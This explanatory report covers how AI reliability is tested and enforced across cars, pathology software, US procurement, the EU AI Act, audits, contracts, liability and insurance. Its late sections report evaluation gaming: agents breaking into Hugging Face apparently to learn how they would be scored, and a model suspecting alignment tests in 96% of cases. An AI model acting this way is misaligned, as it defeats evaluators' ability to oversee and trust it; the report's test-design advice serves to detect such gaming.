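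Waymo says its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing at how many signals a car got stuck. Even that rate would miss the main problem, which is that a blackout makes many cars ask for help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally needs two minutes of help once an hour. About 33 people can answer them. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 400 people.

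A fault test that breaks one thing for one car at a time can't reveal this weakness, and neither can the shop's test plan. The refund assistant normally hands up to 40% of its requests to employees. When the order database goes down for everyone, the assistant hands over all of them, and the employees' caseload grows to at least two and a half times its usual size. The shop should add a trial in which the database fails for all of an afternoon's requests, and measure how long customers wait.

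Waymo said it would update its fleet's software to handle power cuts better. The update gives the cars information about an outage so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. That reduces requests for help, though a car that has lost its connection still needs a safe way to act alone.

### What the new UN regulation leaves to the manufacturer

A broader UN regulation, number 185, covers automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver to fall back on. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the standards forum had approved it. It isn't in force as of December 2026. Under the treaty, countries have six months to object from the date of the notification, which was 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of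 them object.

The new rules resemble a laboratory test less than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

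The regulation also renames the end state "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate. It specifies when a vehicle must reach that condition, but not how or where. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The proposal's examples of acceptable end states range from parking in the nearest spot to stopping in the traffic lane.

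So a badly chosen stopping place may never count as a failure. In an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE noted that the regulation requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe location or comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. The regulation also doesn't define "unsafe location". On that reading, a manufacturer whose cars stopped in the middle of a junction, as Waymo's did, would not have to report the stops under this heading. A crash like Cruise's would presumably be reportable as a crash.

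In July, the working group revised its guidance on what counts as failing to reach the condition. A vehicle now fails if it doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer described in its safety case. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the group removed the passages on the stopping place and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision to its next phase. The manufacturer therefore sets much of the standard it must meet, though unlike a provider under the EU AI Act, it has to defend that standard before an approval authority.

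A test track can reproduce only a few of the situations a driverless car will meet in a city, and a manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can tune the car to them. A safety case therefore has to cover what the tests miss. Inspectors then need a way to reject a weak argument, which the regulation does not consistently provide. In September the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement.

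The next phase may close some of the gaps the two San Francisco cases exposed. The United Kingdom has suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle performs when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. Another guidance proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, concerns driverless vehicles after a collision. It describes an exception for when the vehicle has to move before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. It would let a suitable person take over the controls, and a person at the scene can look under the car before moving it. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

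### The same tissue slide on different scanners

The FDA regulates only some AI-based health software as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Companies bring most moderate-risk devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also sets binding "special controls" for certain classes of device.

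One such class is software that helps pathologists examine scanned tissue slides. The FDA created the class in 2021 when it authorised Paige Prostate, which points out the area of a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer. The special controls in 21 CFR 864.3750 require a precision study with real clinical specimens, including difficult ones. The company has to run the software with several scanners and measure how closely repeated results for the same specimen agree across operators, scans on one scanner, different scanners and sites.

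The study needs more than one scanner because the software's result may depend on which scanner is used. In an invented example, a laboratory scans a slide three times on each of scanners A, B and C, and the software marks it as suspicious on every scan from A and B but as clear on every scan from C.

| Comparison | Pairs of scans | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner | 9 | 9 | 100% |
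| Different scanners | 27 | 9 | 33% |

A hospital that tested only its own scanner would find perfect repeatability, whichever scanner it owned.

The rule sets the conditions and the measure but not a passing threshold. The FDA decides for each device whether the agreement is acceptable, so a company can't be sure in advance how much variation the agency will tolerate. A device that doesn't meet the special controls can't enter the market in that class.

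For AI-enabled devices in general, the FDA has only a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), which is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. "Uncertainty" here means the spread in the company's test results, not a confidence figure shown to the doctor with each result.

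The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that the agency was looking at the comments. The FDA has put the final version on its agenda's "B-list", the lower-priority of two. Until the guidance is final, companies can use the draft mainly to see what reviewers are likely to ask for. They have some reason to follow it, because a reviewer who isn't satisfied can hold up a clearance.

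Pathology software of this kind usually gives the same output for the same image file, so the study concentrates on the steps that produce the file. Suzuki found that language models can give different answers to identical requests, so a precision study for a device built on a rented language model would also have to submit the same file several times, on different days, before varying the scanner.

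### "Acknowledge uncertainty" in US government contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

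This requirement is mandatory ("shall"), but it is weaker than a calibration requirement. It depends on whether the available information is complete, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. If the information is complete, a model that makes an arithmetic mistake with full confidence doesn't breach it. A model could also arguably comply by ending every answer with a warning about incomplete information, which users would soon stop reading.

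On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on how agencies should carry out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told them to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, to amend existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the instructions on to its contracting staff in May. The memorandum doesn't bind national security systems, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

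It attaches no metric, test or pass mark to the duty. Agencies have to request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which describes the product and often includes benchmark scores
- materials that help people use the model properly
- a way to send feedback, for which a general inbox is enough

A vendor could supply all four for a model that never expresses doubt.

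An agency may ask for more if it thinks it needs to, including the system-level instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It may also ask for benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". That comparison could become a real test, since it would expose both a model that hedges everywhere and one that never hedges. But Vought names no benchmark and leaves the agency to decide what score is good enough.

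Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which helps justify terminating the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) therefore advises vendors to study the new clauses. Because the penalty is defined more clearly than the test for a breach, a vendor could lose a contract over a failure that neither side knows how to count. Termination is probably rare in practice, since a vendor given the chance to correct a breach can always change the system's instructions and say that it has acted.

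Agencies could write a proper test themselves if they narrowed the task. Vought mentions a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents as a case where truth-seeking matters more than neutrality. An agency could test such a tool on 300 incidents with contradictory logs and 300 with consistent ones. It might require the tool to point out the contradiction in at least 90% of the first group and to wrongly raise doubts about no more than 5% of the second. These figures are invented, but an employee could grade a test of this size in a few days.

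### Why some of these duties have a test

| | Cars under Regulation 157 | Vehicles under Regulation 185 | Pathology software | Language models bought by US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Graceful failure | Graceful failure | Reproducibility | Stated uncertainty |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to show it | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Company seeking clearance | Vendor, mainly through documents |
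| What the assessor examines | The manoeuvre | Mostly the safety case and monitoring | Agreement between repeated results | No set test |
| Pass mark | Braking and timing limits | Largely the manufacturer's own | FDA's judgement on each device | None |
| If it fails | No approval | No approval | No clearance in that class | Default, if the vendor refuses to correct it |

Pathology software has the best test of the property required of it, even without a published pass mark, because the study measures what the doctor depends on. Regulation 157 sets firmer numerical limits, but they cover how the car stops, not whether it is safe after stopping.

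Both tasks are narrow. The software examines one kind of image, and the lane keeping system follows one kind of road. Their makers can list the conditions of use, such as scanner models or motorway speeds, and a laboratory can easily repeat a trial by scanning the slide again or braking again on a track. A language model bought for general office work has no such list of conditions.

An approval body helps mostly because it can judge a result when nobody has published a limit for it. The FDA can look at 94% agreement and decide whether that is enough for a prostate biopsy. Federal agencies buying language models each have to make that judgement alone, from whatever the vendor sends. But an approval body can't make up for a task that is too broad to test. Regulation 185 will have approval authorities and still rely on the manufacturer's argument. Nobody has to approve the refund assistant,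 but its task is narrow enough for the shop to test it more strictly than the UN will test where a driverless car stops.

Even the car regulators' advantage may shrink, because some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems are difficult to see into, raise reproducibility problems and make it harder to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss requirements specific to these systems, and only then amend the rules.

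## Who tests, who sees the results and what follows a failure

A pass mark binds a supplier only if someone has the right to run the test and the power to act on the result. Outside the regulated sectors, that power can come from general AI law, an audit, a contract, a claim for damages or an insurance policy.

| Route | Tester | Access needed | If the system fails | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
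| EU AI Act | Usually the provider itself | Its own records and systems | No lawful sale, and fines | No numbers to test against |
| Outside audit | A firm that the developer hires | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on who required the audit | The developer pays the auditor |
| Contract | The buyer or an agreed laboratory | A test copy, logs and version records | Lost payment or termination | Small buyers can't dictate terms |
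| Product liability | Experts, after someone is hurt | Evidence that a court orders the company to disclose | Damages | Most financial losses don't count |
| Insurance | The insurer's assessor | Test results and loss records | A higher premium or no cover | Insurers can simply exclude AI |

The access a tester needs also depends on the property being tested. Anyone who can send requests can check whether the assistant's decisions change, and can compare any confidence figures it shows with a private set of right answers. To test graceful failure, the tester has to break the assistant's tools and read its logs. A tester with only a customer's access has to rely on the supplier's claims about graceful failure.

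### Self-assessment and fines in the EU

When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a company that sells software for hiring or credit scoring follows a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body (an assessor approved by a national authority). Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. The missing standards therefore make an outside assessment more likely for biometric systems but do not affect who tests a hiring tool.

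The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under *Chapter XII* of the Act. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and legislators extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" in 2026. A small company with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

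An authority first has to prove a breach, which is difficult when the duty is to be "as resilient as possible". False information is easier to prove. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. If it reports silent failures in 1% of faults and its own logs record 4%, the authority can show that the report was wrong without settling what resilience means. A declared figure therefore helps an authority even if the law sets no pass mark.

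Someone also has to be able to check the figure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can demand information and inspect a company remotely or on site. It can also impose penalties while a breach continues, up to about €137,000 a day for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

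The Omnibus also helps companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes and give them technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers can put that statement in their standard terms, so a company should check for it before planning a product around the system.

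Campaigners who focus on the most powerful models also worry about this dependence on companies' own statements. Three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have written an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. The Commission has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

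### Auditors for six American companies

On 3 December 2026, six US companies agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and the auditor will monitor it from outside (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

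Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the September accord behind these dates is nonbinding, and Faisal adds that it carries no penalty for missing them. A company can also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before anyone has measured anything.

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The Omnibus partly fixes this for the few high-risk systems that come under the AI Office and need outside assessment. The provider pays, but the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment if it does the job badly.

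Even honest audits can mislead the public if the developer chooses which ones to publish. A bad system with a 5% chance of passing will eventually pass if it is audited enough times, and readers who see only that report can't know about the earlier failures. Medical researchers face the same problem and register trials before starting them. Developers could register each audit in advance, with the system version and the pass mark, and publish the result whether or not the system passed.

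A model audit would also leave much of the shop's question unanswered. The auditor might find that the model seldom hides its mistakes, but the shop has added its own instructions, database and payment tool. Only a test of the whole assistant would show what happens when the bank's confirmation is lost or the tool ignores the order date.

### Contracts that pay for honest confidence

Of these routes, only a contract can be used by the shop immediately and with its own numbers. The shop can withhold payment until the assistant passes the test plan, and terminate the contract if a corrected version fails again. US federal agencies can also terminate contracts for language models, but the clauses those contracts must include don't set a pass mark.

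The testing a buyer can demand depends on its bargaining power. A large retailer can ask for a test copy with tools it can deliberately break, while a small shop usually has to accept a model provider's standard terms. The shop may do better to contract with the firm that builds the assistant, which can choose between models and has more to lose if one customer leaves.

The contract could tie part of the supplier's fee to a proper scoring rule instead of setting a single pass mark. Suppose the shop checks every decision and deducts €10 × (confidence − outcome)² from the fee for each one. Over 1,000 decisions, the deduction would be €878 for the assistant that reports 98%, 90% and 85%. It would fall to €855 if the supplier corrected those figures to the true 95%, 85% and 75%, and to €704 for the more informative version, which reports 97% and 62%.

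The supplier can't expect to gain by overstating confidence, but it would gain only €23 by fixing overconfidence that costs the shop €450. The shop could instead deduct its actual costs, €50 for each wrong decision the assistant acts on and €6 for each handover, so that the supplier would gain the full €450 by fixing the problem.

This is also a proper scoring rule, because the supplier does best when the assistant reports a figure above the shop's 88% threshold only if its chance of being right is above 88%. Unlike the Brier score, the rule gives the supplier no reason to correct 98% to 95%, since both figures lead to the same action.

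The shop could check only a random tenth of the decisions and multiply those deductions by ten, which leaves the average payment unchanged. The payments would vary more from month to month, though, and a small supplier might not survive several months of large deductions. Any supplier would also ask for a higher basic fee, since it would be taking over most of the shop's risk. Suppliers would accept the scheme more readily if the monthly deduction were capped, but once the deductions reach the cap, the supplier has nothing more to lose from overconfidence that month.

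### Damages after the event

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new product liability directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive sets no metrics, but it makes test records important in lawsuits. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gave a wrong dose after a sensor failed, the patient's lawyers would ask for the results of its fault tests. A manufacturer remains responsible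 for defects that its own software updates introduce.

A customer who is wrongly denied a €50 refund can't use the directive, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data but not purely financial loss. The customer has to rely on contract or consumer law, or bring a claim like the one against Air Canada. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on claims for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

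Liability can discourage testing. If a company measures a 3% silent failure rate and launches anyway, it gives claimants strong evidence against it, so its lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to test. The presumptions reduce this temptation only if the law requires the company to keep test records, because a court can't order the disclosure of a test that nobody ran. A regulator that wants both liability and honest measurement should therefore make testing compulsory.

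Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that inconsistency itself creates legal risk. It gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. A passenger who was refused could use the three approvals as evidence. The response also cites New York City's chatbot, which in 2024 gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question.

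### What an insurer can price

An insurer can require a test without any new law by refusing to cover a company that hasn't run one, or by charging it more. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has worked with underwriters at Lloyd's of London to offer cover for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That kind of policy needs a measurement of the tool's initial performance, because otherwise nobody can show that it has dropped. But since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

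Insurance suits rare, large losses. The refund assistant's ordinary mistakes would cost about €5,000 a month if it acted on everything, and a policy covering them would cost at least that much, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

Rare losses are harder to measure. Suppose the shop wants insurance against paying the wrong person, and the assistant has made no such payment in 1,000 trials. The true rate could still be 0.3%, or 36 wrong payments in a year of 12,000 requests. An insurer can't set a sensible price when the number could be anywhere from 0 to 36. A payment tool that can send money only to the original account is much better evidence of low risk, so the insurer is likely to ask for that restriction before it asks for more trials.

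### The Princeton proposals

The Princeton researchers sent their response to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, in March 2026. They recommend that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before it moves an agent from a closed test environment into use. These minimums should depend on the job, so a customer service agent that handles money would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant.

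They also want regular retests, because providers update models often and newer models aren't always more reliable. They think NIST could help by standardising test methods, checking the quality of benchmarks and publishing guidance for each kind of use. All of this is advice, and they don't propose a penalty for organisations that ignore it.

For severe failures, Rabanser and colleagues point to engineering standards that tie the permitted failure rate to the consequences. They cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate would take three billion hours of testing without such an error. Agent developers who adopted similar targets would also have to rely on evidence about the design, as aircraft makers do.

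The proposal on incident reporting follows the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which people in aviation report problems anonymously. Organisations would record each AI incident in a standard form and label it with the dimension that failed, for example "consistency", so that others could learn from it. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it also means the reports can't be used to punish anyone, so compulsory reports to authorities would still be needed. The system would also miss silent failures, which nobody has noticed. Organisations can find those only by checking a random sample of closed cases.

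Their last proposal is that the requirements should become stricter as human review falls. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant to an employee who approves each action, they argue, yet unacceptable on its own. The shop can turn this into a calculation:

errors that reach customers = assistant's error rate × (1 − share that employees catch)

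If the assistant is wrong on 10% of requests and the employees catch 80% of its errors, 2% of customers get a wrong decision. To remove the employees without making things worse for customers, the shop would need an assistant with a 2% error rate. If the employees catch only half of the errors, a 5% error rate would be enough. So the shop has to measure its employees' catch rate to know how accurate an unsupervised assistant must be. A rule that gives credit for any "human oversight" would also give credit for employees who click "approve" without reading.

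### Training to the test

A supplier that knows the test requests can train the assistant on them. Suppose the supplier has seen 300 of the shop's 1,000 test requests. The assistant now gets all 300 right and still gets 90% of the others right. Its score rises from 90% to 93%, but customers notice no improvement.

Hidden test sets prevent this only once, because the supplier can store requests sent through its service. The contract should forbid training on these requests, and the tester should write or collect new ones for each full test. Mixing in 200 old requests helps detect cheating, since an assistant that does much better on them than on new requests of the same difficulty has probably trained on them.

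A reproducibility test is even easier to cheat. The supplier can save each decision and return it when the same request arrives again, so the decision never changes. To prevent this, the tester can copy the order in a test database under another customer's name and number before the second run. This test is slightly stricter than one for exact repeatability because it also requires that decisions not depend on the customer's name, but shops want that anyway.

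An agent may also look for the answers without any instruction from the supplier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them. The answers and the scoring program should therefore be on a machine that the agent can't reach, and the tester should check that machine's logs for attempts to access it.

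### A different system in service

The assistant that customers use may differ from the one that passed testing. A supplier might switch to a cheaper model at busy times, shorten the model's reasoning or send requests through another cloud provider. Suzuki's tests showed that the choice of provider alone can greatly change how much a model's output varies.

The basic remedy is to record which version of the system made each live decision, so that the shop can compare it with the version in the contract's annex. Because the supplier writes that record, the shop should also send test requests through the ordinary customer channel at random times, as retailers do with mystery shoppers.

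For this check, the shop can resend 200 requests from the approval test. An assistant that normally changes 0.8% of its decisions would change one or two of the 200. Six or more changes would occur less than 1% of the time if the assistant had not been altered, so the shop would have good reason to ask the supplier what it had changed.

Even an honest provider will update its system after approval. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment don't count. This exemption is reasonable for a change with known limits, such as a monthly adjustment to the formula that rescales confidence. But a provider could describe its plans so broadly that almost any change fits, and under internal control it judges its own description.

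A contract can list what triggers a retest instead of using the word "substantial". For the refund assistant, the list would include a new model, tool, temperature setting or rescaling formula, new instructions, a change to the shop's refund policy, and a fixed date even if nothing has changed. The supplier should keep the old version running until the new one passes.

A full test costs about €6,700. If the model changes every month, testing it fully each time would cost €80,000 a year, more than the assistant's mistakes would cost, so the shop needs a shorter test for small changes. With 100 new requests, the shop would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%, but not one from 90% to 87%. Several small updates could each pass the short test and together do real damage, which the full test on a fixed date is meant to catch.

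### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Regulators exposed this in 2015, and the EU later added emissions tests on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluators can no longer assume that the model would behave the same way when it believes the situation is real, although the figure doesn't prove that its suspicion made it behave better.

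A routine refund request probably looks less like a test than a scenario designed to tempt a model into misconduct. Faults make a request look more like a test, especially if the order database fails in the same way 130 times in one afternoon. To make the tests harder to recognise, the tester can spread the faults over several weeks, copy error messages from real breakdowns and use recent customer messages with their typos. The tester can also run the same faults with an obvious sign of testing, such as a customer called "Test User 7". If the assistant reports failures more often with the sign than without it, its behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test.

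The better check is to compare the test with real use. Suppose the assistant failed silently in 0.2% of the test faults. The shop has about 20 real faults a month, so after five months it can examine 100. If the silent failure rate were still 0.2%, the chance of two or more silent failures among those 100 would be less than 2%. Finding two or more would therefore justify suspending the assistant's permission to pay, whatever it scored before launch.

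Developers can also look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This may become less useful. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Whether fixed pass marks come too early

The Princeton group's own work gives regulators good reason to be cautious. Its March proposals drew on the February preprint, whose mistaken formula made outcome consistency look too low. A pass mark based on those scores would have become much easier to meet once the researchers corrected the formula. Their fault test was probably too easy as well.

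In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time.

Measured requirements could make the burden on suppliers less equal, because a test costs the same whatever the size of the company. Showing that an assistant fails silently in less than 1% of faults takes 299 trials without a silent failure, whether the supplier has five employees or 50,000. If one €6,700 test covers all of a supplier's customers, it costs €1,340 per customer for a supplier with five customers and €1.34 for one with 5,000. Large companies can also afford to run the test privately many times before the official attempt.

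The Omnibus gives smaller companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but neither reduces the number of trials. Shared testing would help more. Each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out AI systems, by 2 August 2027. The AI Office may set up another, with priority access for smaller companies. A sandbox that kept a stock of hidden, labelled requests and a fault injector could spread the largest costs over many suppliers.

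Measured requirements can also help small suppliers, because buyers who can't measure reliability tend to choose a familiar name. If a five-person company can show that its assistant reports 99% of its failures and a famous competitor's reports only 90%, the competitor can't easily make up for that difference with marketing.

The evidence seems to favour settling the test method before setting a pass mark. A law could require a supplier to publish its results on a named test, along with the raw outcomes, so that anyone can recalculate the results if a formula turns out to be wrong. Pass marks could follow for narrow uses where the harm is known, each with an expiry date. Waiting for legal pass marks has risks, since buyers are already letting agents spend money. But a buyer can set a pass mark in a contract now and correct it at the next renewal, which is much quicker than amending a law.

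### Who gets to write the standards

The choice of metric can determine which systems pass. The assistant that attaches 90% confidence to every decision would meet a limit on ECE but fail a well-chosen limit on the Brier score. Companies that sell such systems have an interest in which metric is chosen, and outsiders can't see whose experts are choosing it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the setting of AI standards. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public. The group had already asked the Commission for some of these documents. The Commission replied that it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

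In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission described standardisation as a private activity that it monitors but doesn't run. Seven of its officials follow the drafting committee, JTC 21, as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, but it says it can't interfere in the technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements. It could probably refuse to cite a calibration standard with a weak metric only by showing that the standard fell short of Article 15, which doesn't mention calibration.

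Harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to them once they are finished. The court didn't decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). Access to the finished text comes too late for a small supplier to influence the metric.

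Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions.

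The Commission doesn't have to follow them, but legislators could go further. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Parliament and the Council could use it to require the standards bodies to publish their minutes and disclose publicly who employs the experts who write the drafts.
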